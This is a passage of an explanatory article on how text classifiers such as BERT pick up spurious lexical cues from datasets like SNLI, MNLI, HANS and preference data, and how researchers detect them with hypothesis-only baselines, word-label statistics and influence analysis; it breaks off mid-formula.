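# Spurious lexical cues in text classifiers and how influence analysis reveals them

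## Text classifiers, subword tokens and spurious cues

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as "toxic" or "not toxic". It learns from a training set of labeled texts, picking up whatever patterns help it reproduce the labels, and these patterns may not reflect what the text means. A spurious lexical cue is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark that a classifier can use in place of meaning. Researchers find such cues with influence analysis, which traces a prediction back to the training examples that affected it.

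Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, trained a toxicity classifier on 5,000 tweets and then hid single symbols and words from it. Although neither "@" nor "!" makes a tweet abusive, hiding "@" changed the predicted label in 10.5% of the tweets that contained it, and hiding "!" did so in 7.6%, compared with 1.8% for a randomly chosen word or symbol.

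### From pretraining to a prediction

That classifier, like most in this literature, started from BERT, a language model that Google researchers released in 2018. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes two stages of training. In pretraining, the model reads about 3.3 billion words of unlabelled text from books and English Wikipedia. The procedure hides some of the words and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine what it computes, 110 million in the base version) until the model can predict the hidden words from their context. In fine-tuning, developers continue training the pretrained model on labelled examples of the task they care about. Fine-tuning takes little computation, and three passes over the labelled data were enough for the standard benchmarks.

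Fine-tuning can change all of a model's parameters or only some. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) froze the first eight of BERT's twelve layers and trained the rest on 10,000 examples, largely because influence scores take so much computation. BERT is small by 2026 standards, but researchers in this field still use it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) chose BERT and its more heavily pretrained successor, RoBERTa, because earlier work had established which spurious features each relies on, so they could check a new method against a known answer.

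To classify a text, BERT places a special marker in front of it. After the last layer, the vector at the marker's position (768 numbers in the base version) stands for the whole text. Fine-tuning adds one new component, a matrix of weights with one row per label. Multiplying the vector by that matrix gives a score $z_k$ for each label $k$, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

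$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

The classifier predicts the label with the highest probability, and that probability is the prediction confidence. Suppose a tweet scores 2 for "toxic" and 0 for "non-toxic". The softmax converts these scores to probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, so the classifier predicts "toxic" with a confidence of 0.88.

The loss measures how far the model went wrong on one example. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, $\ell = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gave to the correct label $y$. If the tweet really is toxic, the loss is 0.13; if it is not, the loss is 2.13. Training is then a search for the parameters $\theta$ that make the total loss over the $n$ training examples as small as possible, which Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, write in essentially this form:

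$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i, \theta)$$

The search uses the gradient $\nabla_\theta \ell$, a list with one entry per parameter, each giving the rate at which the loss rises when that parameter rises slightly. The simplest training step moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta \ell$, where the learning rate $\eta$ scales the step. Examples that the model already gets right with high confidence have little effect on the step. The derivative of the loss with respect to the correct label's score is $p_y - 1$, which is −0.12 if the tweet above is toxic and −0.88 if it is not.

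Because all examples share the same parameters, a training step on one tweet also changes the loss on every other text. The influence scores in later sections build on this link, and two variations matter for these scores. First, Han and colleagues compute the loss against the label the model predicted, whether or not it is correct. This loss is $-\log$ of the model's confidence, so it falls as confidence rises. Second, one can take the gradient with respect to a piece of the input instead of the parameters, which shows how much the loss would change if that piece changed slightly.

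### How a rare word becomes several tokens

The input to a text classifier is a sequence of tokens. A token that is only part of a word is called a subword fragment. BERT's tokenizer, WordPiece, represents every text using a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure. The tokenizer first splits the text at spaces and punctuation marks. Within each word, it takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the beginning, then repeats this with what remains until it reaches the end. Entries that start with "##" can only continue a word, so "johanson" may become "johan" and "##son".

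Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze (2021), in *Superbizarre Is Not Superb*, give a more awkward case, the word "antimicrosoft":

1. The longest entry that matches the beginning is "anti". That leaves "microsoft".
2. The vocabulary does contain "microsoft", but only as the start of a word. In this position the tokenizer would need "##microsoft", and there is no such entry. The longest one that fits is "##mic".
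3. "##ros" and "##oft" use up the rest.

The tokenizer has split the company's name into three fragments, none of which means anything. Sometimes a split produces a real but unrelated word, as when "overseasoned" becomes "overseas" and "##oned". Hofmann and colleagues found that WordPiece broke up the stem in about 90% of prefixed words, averaged over the different prefixes, and in roughly half of words with a suffix. Common words are split less often, and "stabilize" has its own vocabulary entry.

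Each entry in the vocabulary has a learned vector, called an embedding. The table of these vectors is the model's first layer and holds about 23 million of BERT's 110 million parameters. The model looks up each token's vector, adds information about the token's position, and passes the result to the layers above, which combine it with those of neighbouring tokens. If a combination of tokens is frequent enough, those layers can store a meaning for the whole. "Mobilize" splits into "mob", "##ili" and "##ze", but it occurs 6,904 times in the English Wikipedia, so Hofmann and colleagues argue that pretraining can store its meaning in the weights. "Templatize" does not occur there, so the model has to infer its meaning from "te", "##mp", "##lat" and "##ize".

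The row for "##oft" is the same whatever word the fragment came from. The model treats the fragment as a separate feature, which can correlate with a label in the training data independently of the word a human reader sees. The same is true of "!", because the tokenizer always splits at punctuation, so the exclamation mark is a separate token with its own vector in every tweet that contains one.

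### Natural language inference and the datasets

Much of the research on cues concerns natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a premise sentence entails a hypothesis sentence, contradicts it or does neither. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a typical set of sentences. The premise is the photo caption "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock."

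| Hypothesis | Correct label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| There are at least three people on a loading dock. | Entailment | One woman and two men make three. |
| A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. | Neutral | The caption is silent about her motive. |
| A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. | Contradiction | Selling means taking money. |

The correct label depends on the relation between the two sentences. But the contradictory hypothesis contains "not", so a classifier that had learned to associate "not" with contradiction would label it correctly without using the premise. Other cues depend on both sentences, such as lexical overlap, which is the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. A classifier may treat high overlap as a sign of entailment, but that rule would fail here because the overlap is 40% for the entailed hypothesis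 and 50% for the neutral one.

The example comes from SNLI, which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues built by paying crowd workers to write the hypotheses (*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, 2015). Williams, Nangia and Bowman extended the method beyond photo captions to make MNLI (*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, 2017). McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen designed HANS as a test on which rules of thumb such as "high overlap means entailment" often give the wrong answer (*Right for the Wrong Reasons*, 2019).

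| Dataset | What the classifier reads | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | A photo caption and a hypothesis (570,152 pairs) | Entailment, neutral, contradiction |
| MNLI | A sentence from one of ten genres of speech and writing, and a hypothesis (433,000 pairs) | Entailment, neutral, contradiction |
| HANS | A premise that contains every word of its hypothesis (30,000 pairs) | Entailment, non-entailment |
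| SST-2 | A sentence or phrase from a film review | Positive, negative |
| IMDB | A whole film review | Positive, negative |
| AG News | A short news item | World, sports, business, science and technology |
| DWMW17 | A tweet (25,000 in all; the source of the toxicity case above) | Hate speech, offensive, non-toxic |
| BoolQ | A Wikipedia passage and a question about it | Yes, no |
| CivilComments | A comment from a news site (about 269,000 for training) | Toxic, non-toxic |

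HANS has two labels and MNLI has three, so researchers who train on one and test on the other merge MNLI's "neutral" and "contradiction" into "non-entailment".

### Artifacts, cues and reliance

In a dataset of tweets, "!" and insults may both correlate with the toxic label, but only an insult is a good reason to call a tweet toxic. Pezeshkpour and colleagues explain the difference using two distributions. $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution that the collection procedure actually samples from. $\mathcal{D}^*$ is the ideal distribution, which represents the intended task; one might approximate it by having well-trained annotators label a careful sample of the texts the classifier will be used on. Let $f(x)$ be 1 if text $x$ has some feature, such as containing "!", and 0 otherwise. The feature is a dataset artifact if $f(x)$ correlates with the label in $\mathcal{D}$ but not in $\mathcal{D}^*$.

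Under this definition, every individual example can be correct, as Gururangan and colleagues stress. The hypothesis about the woman who takes no money is a valid contradiction. The problem is that the sample has too many contradictions built the same way.

The definition's weakness is that nobody can sample from $\mathcal{D}^*$, so calling something an artifact always involves a judgement about what the task is. IMDB reviews sometimes include a rating such as "8/10", which is excellent evidence of what the reviewer thought. Pezeshkpour and colleagues count it as an artifact because they take the task to be inferring sentiment from free text. An exclamation mark may not strictly be an artifact, because angry people may well use more of them in any fair sample of tweets, but a classifier that labels a birthday greeting toxic because of one is still wrong.

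Ravuru and Srivastava define an artifact without using the ideal distribution, as any attribute $a$ that shifts the probability of a label in the training data, $P(Y=y \mid A=a) \neq P(Y=y)$. Anyone with the dataset can compute this, but the definition includes legitimate attributes, such as "wonderful" in a positive film review, so further tests are needed to separate them from the spurious ones. The narrower definition depends on judgement but is closer to what people mean by the word, and "dataset artifact" has that sense from here on. A spurious cue is a feature, either a single token or a pattern such as lexical overlap, that a classifier could use in place of meaning. Reliance is a trained classifier's actual use of a cue.

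Checking whether a dataset contains a correlation requires only counting, without a model. In MNLI, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present as when it is absent (this figure is the odds ratio). If a third of the pairs without "never" are contradictions, then about 59% of the pairs with it are.

Counting cannot show whether a model uses the correlation. One pattern that Ravuru and Srivastava found in MNLI, "always" or "every" in the premise together with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, has an odds ratio of 10.01, but it failed their test of reliance for both BERT and RoBERTa. Three other patterns linked to contradiction passed for BERT and failed for RoBERTa, although both models had learned from the same data. Establishing reliance requires changing the text and checking whether the output changes, as Pezeshkpour and colleagues did when they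 hid the "!".

A model that relies on a cue in general may still make a particular prediction for another reason. Hiding "!" flipped the label in only 7.6% of the tweets that had one. Han and colleagues point out that results on HANS have the same limit. A model that predicts entailment far too often is probably relying on overlap for some pairs, but the total does not show how much overlap mattered for any one pair. Influence scores are useful here because each one applies to a single prediction and estimates how much one training example raised or lowered the model's confidence in it.

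## How benchmark datasets come to give away their labels

Counting shows that a word and a label go together, but not why. In SNLI and MNLI, the main reason is how the hypotheses were written. Crowd workers received a premise and wrote three hypotheses for it: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that workers adopted a few habits to work faster. Each habit made certain words more common under one label.

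### Writing habits that mark a label

The easiest way to contradict a caption is to deny it. In an example from *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), "A boy in a large pool" becomes "Nobody is in a pool". Words like "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" therefore mark contradictions. Another easy way is to say that the people in the photo are asleep, because captions mostly describe activities that a sleeping person cannot be doing. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) lists the ten most frequent words that give away a contradiction in SNLI, including "sleeping", "asleep" and "sleeps". The list also includes "cat", probably because so many of the photos show dogs.

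Workers wrote entailed hypotheses by making the premise vaguer. They replaced "dog" with "animal", "guitar" with "instrument", "beach" with "outdoors", and exact numbers with "some" or "at least". For neutral hypotheses, they added a plausible detail that the premise left open, often an adjective ("tall", "sad", "favorite") or a motive.

Sentence length is also a clue to the label. Half of the SNLI hypotheses with 12 or more tokens are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailed. Some workers seem to have produced entailments just by deleting words from the premise. 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses.

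SNLI's instructions to workers probably strengthened these cues. They gave one worked example, whose premise was "Two dogs are running through a field". The entailed hypothesis was "There are animals outdoors", and the neutral one had puppies running "to catch a stick". In the dataset, "animal" and "outdoors" were among the five strongest single-word signs of entailment, and purpose clauses were a sign of neutrality. But none of the words that signal a label is very frequent. Gururangan and colleagues take this to mean that workers had many different habits, so deleting a handful of words would not remove the cues.

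### Classifying a hypothesis without its premise

If the hypotheses carry these traces, a classifier should be able to guess the label without the premise. Gururangan and colleagues tested this with fastText, a simple program that represents a text by its words and pairs of adjacent words. Trained on SNLI's hypotheses alone, it labelled 67.0% of the test set correctly, while always choosing the most frequent label would have scored 34.3%. On MNLI's two test sets it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, against about 35% for the most frequent label.

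They then used fastText to split the test sets into an "easy" set, which it classified correctly, and a "hard" set, which it did not. Three leading NLI models of the time, which did have access to the premise, all did much worse on the hard set. The best model's accuracy fell from 93.4% to 72.7% on SNLI and from 87.6% to 64.1% on MNLI. One would expect this drop if the models relied on cues in the hypothesis, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because hypotheses that fool fastText may be difficult for other reasons too. The 72.7% on SNLI is also still about twice what guessing would achieve.

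Poliak and colleagues ran the same kind of test on ten datasets, using a neural network that encodes only the hypothesis. They chose datasets created in three different ways: people wrote the hypotheses, people only judged existing sentence pairs, or a program converted annotations from another task into premises and hypotheses.

| Dataset | Origin of the labelled pairs | Hypothesis only | Most frequent label |
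|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | People wrote hypotheses | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MNLI (development set) | People wrote hypotheses | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SciTail | People judged pairs | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | People judged pairs | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| SICK, MPE, ADD-1 | People judged pairs | No gain | 56.9%, 42.4%, 85.3% |
| SPR | Conversion | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| FN+ | Conversion | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| DPR | Conversion | No gain | 50.0% |

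The two datasets with human-written hypotheses leak their labels the most relative to the baseline, which fits the explanation that writers' habits give labels away. Datasets built in other ways can also leak labels. FN+ has few give-away words, but its builders made many hypotheses by swapping single words in a sentence, and some swaps produced ungrammatical sentences ("That is the way the system creations"). Poliak and colleagues read 100 hypotheses that the network had classified correctly, and found that 88% of the 50 entailed ones were grammatical, compared with only 20% of the 50 that were not entailed.

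SPR is harder to judge. Its hypotheses attribute properties to things, and the network correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected the claim that a campaign was sentient. It could do this without the premise because the answers follow from the meanings of the words. Poliak and colleagues treat this as a different kind of bias, and not strictly a mistake, since a person would do the same.

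### The word "not" in a test of argument

A hypothesis-only score shows that cues are available. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, went further and asked how much of one model's success such cues explained. They used the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, in which each item has a claim, a reason for it and two candidate warrants, which are unstated assumptions that would connect the reason to the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is "Other search engines don't redirect to Google". The wrong one, that all other search engines do redirect to Google, would support the opposite claim.

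The large version of BERT reached 77% on this task in its best run, three points below people without training. This was suspicious because the task requires background knowledge about search engines and monopolies and has only 1,210 training items. The best run also overstated BERT's usual performance. The median over 20 runs was 71.2%, and training failed altogether in five of them.

Niven and Kao defined three quantities to measure how useful a word $k$ would be to a model that picked warrants by their wording. A word can help only if it occurs in one warrant and not in the other. Let $r_k$ be the number of items in which only the right warrant contains the word, and $w_k$ the number in which only the wrong one does. The word's applicability is the total of the two:

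$$\alpha_k = r_k + w_k$$

Productivity is the share of those items in which the warrant with the word is the right one:

$$\pi_k = \frac{r_k}{r_k + w_k}$$

Coverage is the share of all $n$ items to which the word applies, $\xi_k = \alpha_k / n$. With two warrants, a word is worth using if its productivity is above 0.5.

The strongest single-word cue was "not". Picking the warrant that contains it is right 61% of the time, and this rule applies to 64% of the items. Someone who followed the rule where it applied and guessed at random elsewhere would score about 57% over the whole dataset. On the test set, the rule is right only 52% of the time when it applies, and the same strategy would score under 52%. "Not" alone therefore cannot explain a score in the seventies. Niven and Kao found many weaker cues, including "is", "do", "are" and the phrase "will not", and their analysis of the easiest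 items suggested that BERT had learned when to ignore "not" and use something else.

To measure the cues together, they trained BERT on the warrants alone, which makes the task meaningless because there is no longer an argument to complete. Its best run scored 71%. Adding the reason raised the best score by four points, and adding the claim instead raised it by two. They add these gains to the 71% to account for all of the 77%. That sum is unreliable because it combines the luckiest runs of separate experiments, and the median fell when they added the reason or the claim.

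Niven and Kao's second experiment is more convincing. The wrong warrant supports the opposite claim, so it becomes the right one when the claim is negated. They added a copy of every item with the claim negated, so that each warrant was correct once and incorrect once and no word in it could favour either answer. They trained BERT on the original data and tested it on the balanced set. Its best score fell to 53%, and its median was 50%.

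Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension, which is hard to dispute for the models they trained. Their result doesn't show that BERT could never learn the task, because the training data was so full of cues that BERT could fit it while learning little else.

### HANS and the overlap between two sentences

Balancing the warrants worked because the cues were words in one part of the input. Lexical overlap, however, depends on both sentences, so a hypothesis-only classifier cannot detect it. McCoy and colleagues built HANS to test whether models relied on overlap and on two narrower versions of it.

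| Rule | Assumption | Pair on which it fails | MNLI pairs for and against | BERT on HANS pairs where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 and 261 | 16% |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 1,274 and 72 | 4% |
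| Constituent | A premise entails any complete phrase or clause within it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 1,004 and 58 | 16% |

A model might pick these rules up because they are right far more often than they are wrong in MNLI. Even the 261 counterexamples to the overlap rule are weaker evidence against it than their number suggests. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks (premise "I don't care", hypothesis "I care"), so a model can keep the overlap rule and learn a second rule about negation.

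McCoy and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates for each rule, five where it gives the right answer and five where it fails, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. To rule out other explanations for failure, they chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in either order, so a model cannot reject a hypothesis for being absurd. They also chose verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI in the constructions the test needs.

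After fine-tuning on MNLI, BERT scored 84% on the MNLI test set and at least 95% on the HANS pairs whose premise entailed the hypothesis. On the pairs without entailment, it scored far below the 50% expected from guessing. It scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" followed by "The lawyer saw the doctor". Difficulty alone does not explain these errors, since crowd workers averaged 76% on HANS, with nearly the same accuracy on both labels, and three linguists averaged 97%.

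To test whether the fault lay in the model or the data, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs in the style of HANS to MNLI's training set, about 8% of its size, and trained BERT again. It then scored 100% on HANS without losing accuracy on MNLI, so the architecture was capable of the task. BERT may have partly memorised the templates. When the researchers withheld the templates for entailed passive sentences from training, it got every one of those pairs wrong, probably because the remaining passive examples were all non-entailed. But the training did transfer somewhat to comparative sentences, a construction that HANS lacks. On another research group's examples, accuracy rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

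### Two statistics for finding telling words

McCoy and colleagues started from a hypothesis about what models might do. To search a dataset without one, researchers score every word by how strongly it goes with each label. Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

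$$\mathrm{PMI}(w, y) = \log \frac{p(w, y)}{p(w)\,p(y)} = \log \frac{p(y \mid w)}{p(y)}$$

Suppose a dataset has three equally common labels, and a word appears with the label "contradiction" in 40% of its occurrences. Its PMI with that label is $\log(0.40/0.33)$, or 0.18. The score is the same whether the word occurred 900 times or 30, although 12 contradictions out of 30 could easily be chance. A word that occurs only once always has a label share of 100%. Gururangan and colleagues dealt with this by adding a constant of their choosing, 100, to each word's raw count with each label. This cuts the PMI to 0.14 for the word that occurs 900 times and to 0.02 for the word that occurs 30 times.

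Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, replace it with a standard statistical test. If $\hat{p}$ is the share of a word's $n$ occurrences that come with a given label, and $p_0$ is the share one would expect if the word carried no information, then

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation. For the word above, $p_0$ is one third and the numerator is 0.067. With 900 occurrences, the denominator is 0.0157, so $z$ is about 4.2. With 30 occurrences, the denominator is 0.086 and $z$ is about 0.8.

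A $z$ of 4.2 would be very strong evidence for one word chosen in advance. But Gardner and colleagues tested all 28,000 words in SNLI's vocabulary, and at the usual 1% level about 280 words unrelated to the label would exceed the threshold by chance. They therefore divided the 1% by 28,000, which raises the threshold to a $z$ of about 5. The word with 900 occurrences would need roughly 1,230 at the same label share to reach it.

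The test picks out common words that are slightly associated with one label, and a ranking by PMI puts these words far down the list. In SNLI, "for" and "to" have the two highest values for "neutral", and "there" has the highest for "entailment". "There" and "to" both appear in the guidelines' example about the dogs.

Gardner and colleagues also checked whether such slight correlations between words and labels affect a model. They gave single-word inputs to a version of ALBERT (a smaller relative of BERT) fine-tuned on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest $z$ and the 50 with the lowest. The high-$z$ words raised the predicted probability of their label by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. The authors acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not show how the model treats the same words in a sentence.

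Neither statistic finds combinations unless someone lists them first. *GrASP* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Choshen and colleagues, 2021) presents a program that searches for patterns of words and grammatical categories. In SNLI hypotheses labelled entailment or contradiction, the program found that a noun followed closely by a form of "be" and then a word such as "outside" or "outdoors" indicated entailment with 97% precision.

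### Should a single word carry any information?

The $z$-statistic needs a value for $p_0$, and choosing one means deciding what a dataset without spurious cues would look like. Gardner and colleagues call a task a competency problem if every label is equally likely given any single feature, and they argue that all complex language understanding tasks are of this kind. In their view, even "amazing" should not predict the sentiment of a film review, because a competent reader knows that it can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence. If they are right, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious.

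They also give a simple model of how real data departs from this ideal. With two labels, imagine that a writer draws examples from an unbiased supply, and each time "amazing" turns up in a negative review, throws the example back with probability $r$. Of the examples with "amazing" that remain, a share of

$$p(\text{positive} \mid \text{amazing}) = \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

is positive. If $r$ is 0.5, the share is two thirds. Collecting more data from the same writers does not bring it back to one half. It only reduces the noise, so that smaller biases become statistically significant.

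Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this groups very different correlations together. Suppose reviewers like pizza, so both "pizza" and "amazing" in "the pizza was amazing" correlate with a positive label. Other reviewers may well dislike pizza, but hardly anyone uses "amazing" to express disappointment. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" also leaves the correct label unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Eisenstein calls the label counterfactually invariant to a feature when changing the feature never changes the correct label.

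He then shows with a toy grammar that being uninformative and being irrelevant are separate properties. In the first case, the grammar produces reviews of pizza and sushi in these proportions:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | $(1+\alpha)/4$ | $(1-\alpha)/4$ |
| Sushi | $(1-\alpha)/4$ | $(1+\alpha)/4$ |

A review of pizza is positive with probability $(1+\alpha)/2$, which is 80% when $\alpha$ is 0.6. The word "pizza" therefore helps predict the label, even though replacing it with "sushi" never changes the label.

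The second case concerns negation. Suppose positive and negative reviews are equally common and a tenth of each use negation ("wasn't disappointing", "wasn't great"). Favourable adjectives then appear in 90% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones, though nobody would call the data biased. Both the adjective and the negation would be uninformative only if exactly half of all reviews used negation. Both would then count as harmless under Gardner and colleagues' test, although changing either one would still reverse the correct label. Eisenstein concludes that almost every word in real data will be informative, and that identifying the dangerous correlations requires knowledge of the task.

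Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, accept that any word can mislead, and ask what happens if one tries to remove every correlation between words and labels. Their first example is a training set of four phrases, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. The set is balanced because each word occurs once with each label. A model can still memorise the pairs, learn that "very good" is positive and get "not very good" wrong. Preventing this would require balancing pairs of words as well, then triples and so on. But once the balancing covers combinations as long as the longest text, a model has nothing left to learn the task from. They leave open whether there is a useful point in between.

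They also doubt that complete balance is desirable. When a text leaves something out, people fall back on likely assumptions, for instance that someone who receives a gift is happy. A model that had unlearned all such correlations could not do this. They make an exception for social stereotypes, which they agree are worth trying to remove. In other cases, they would rather let a model decline to answer. They gave RoBERTa, fine-tuned on SST-2, the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which could be praise or complaint. The model answered "positive" with 99.99% confidence.

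*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) agrees with Eisenstein in distinguishing features that are irrelevant to the label from features that affect the label but do not determine it alone, and argues that the second kind is more common in language tasks. The word "not" in an NLI hypothesis is an example of the second kind. Adding it to a sentence often changes the correct label, but its presence alone does not make a contradiction.

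Part of the disagreement is about purpose. Gardner and colleagues grant that using "amazing" is sensible if the goal is to classify film reviews accurately, but they object to treating it as evidence that a machine understands language. They assume that every word is uninformative under the ideal distribution $\mathcal{D}^*$ that defines a dataset artifact. This makes artifacts easy to count but includes many that no one would want to remove. Eisenstein's criterion is closer to what people mean by a spurious cue, but it cannot be computed from the data. In practice, then, a high $z$ is useful for listing possible spurious cues for someone to judge.

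### Leaks in current benchmarks and preference data

Most of these findings concern datasets from the 2010s. Since then, developers have begun using language models instead of hurried crowd workers to write the examples. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, tested whether this removes the cues. They gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, all models from 2023, nearly the same instructions as SNLI's workers, and had each write hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises. A BERT classifier given only the hypothesis scored 72% on the human-written ones and between 86% and 96% on the machine-written ones.

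The models' writing patterns resembled the crowd workers' but were more uniform. GPT-4 very often wrote contradictions that described the people in the photo as swimming. The word "swimming" occurs more than 16,000 times in its training hypotheses, and 92% of those occurrences are in contradictions. In Mistral's set, 99% of the hypotheses with a capitalised "There" are entailed. Proebsting and Poliak suspect that the model copied the word from the example in the prompt, much as the crowd workers seem to have done. A simple classifier using only ten words exceeded 60% accuracy on each machine-written set, but on SNLI it barely beat always guessing the most frequent label. Proebsting and Poliak deliberately left the models' output unfiltered, so a carefully screened dataset could contain fewer of these cues.

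*Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) is a broader audit of 14 benchmarks, including several that developers use to evaluate chatbots. It reduces each answer or hypothesis to six numbers that don't measure its truth: how many negations it has, whether it opens with one, how much it hedges, its length in words, the average length of its tokens and how varied its vocabulary is. It then tests how well a simple linear classifier can predict the label from these numbers. It reports the area under the curve (AUC), which for two labels is the probability that the classifier scores a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance.

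| Benchmark | What it tests | AUC from six surface features |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | Spotting invented answers | 0.973 |
| MedHallu | Spotting invented medical answers | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA | Resisting common misconceptions | 0.715 |
| MNLI | Inference | 0.641 |
| SNLI | Inference | 0.591 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions | 0.525 |
| PIQA | Physical common sense | 0.509 |

In HaluEval QA, answer length gives away the label. Invented answers average 11.2 words and correct ones 2.3. A later benchmark, HaluBench, took 10,000 of its 14,900 examples from HaluEval QA and inherited the flaw. In TruthfulQA, where the classifier picked out correct answers with 68.9% accuracy, the main cue is negation. The dispute about spurious words applies here too, because the questions are about misconceptions and a true answer often has to deny one. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a general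 test of truthfulness should not reveal so much through its wording.

A dataset that scores low in this audit may still contain cues to its labels. SNLI is near the bottom of the table, yet fastText could correctly label two thirds of it from the hypotheses alone. BoolQ scores close to chance, but Gardner and colleagues tested individual words in its questions and found that many correlated with one answer.

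At least one recent dataset, *SEA-NLI* (2026), a set of inference problems about Southeast Asian cultures, seems to have avoided the problem. Two versions of Google's Gemma 3 had F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, between 77 and 88 with the premise and between 21 and 29 without it, below the 33.3 expected from guessing. The models appear to have only been prompted. If so, this test was easier to pass than the ones from 2018, because a model that hasn't been trained on the dataset has had no chance to learn its particular cues. A model that mostly answers "neutral" when the premise is missing would also get a low F1, even if the hypotheses contained cues.

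Preference datasets, which contain pairs of responses to the same prompt with a label for the better one, can also give away their labels. Developers use them to train reward models, whose scores then steer the training of a chatbot. Choosing the better response is a classification task, so a reward model can learn spurious cues like any other classifier. *RM-R1* (2025) documents an extreme case in Skywork Reward Preference 80K, which collects such pairs from several sources. In one source, which supplies about 30% of the pairs, every rejected response contains a formatting marker for the start of a chat turn and no accepted response does. In Niven and Kao's terms, that token has a productivity of 100% and a coverage of about 30%. *RM-R1* excludes the whole source from its own training data.

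More often the cue is stylistic. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that reward models and language models acting as judges preferred a response with more structure, such as lists, in 89.5% of comparisons and a wordier one in 60.1%. It traces such preferences partly to training data where the chosen responses more often have these features. In RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models, Ravuru and Srivastava found an odds ratio of 161 for apologetic refusals in the safety subset, but no significant cue in the subset on following precise instructions.

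## How subword fragments and single tokens come to decide predictions

A subword fragment has the same vector in every word that contains it, so an association with a label learned from one word can carry over to another. If a rare word occurs mostly with one label, fine-tuning adjusts its fragments' vectors, or the layers that process them, toward that label. An unrelated word that contains one of these fragments then moves predictions toward the same label. The size of this effect depends on the training data and on how the model combines a fragment with its context.

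### How training ties a fragment to a label

Take a simplified classifier in which every token adds a number to the score for "toxic". Token $t$ has the vector $e_t$, and a single vector $u$ reads all of them, so the score is $z = \sum_t u \cdot e_t$ and the probability of "toxic" is $p = 1/(1+\exp(-z))$. Suppose a tweet labelled toxic contains "##oft" once. The derivative of the loss with respect to $z$ is $p - 1$, so a training step changes the fragment's vector to

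$$e_{\text{oft}} \leftarrow e_{\text{oft}} + \eta\,(1-p)\,u$$

The fragment's contribution to the score, $u \cdot e_{\text{oft}}$, rises by $\eta(1-p)\lVert u \rVert^2$ in every text that contains "##oft". A non-toxic tweet containing the fragment pushes the vector the opposite way. For a common token such as "the", which occurs with both labels, the pushes largely cancel. A fragment that occurs in five tweets, all toxic, gets five pushes in the same direction.

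Rare tokens often have lopsided labels purely by chance. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021) estimates how many. If $V$ tokens carry no information about the label and each occurs in a share $q$ of $D$ training texts, the expected number that look informative is

$$V\left(1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\right)\right), \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{D}\left(\frac{1}{q} - 1\right)$$

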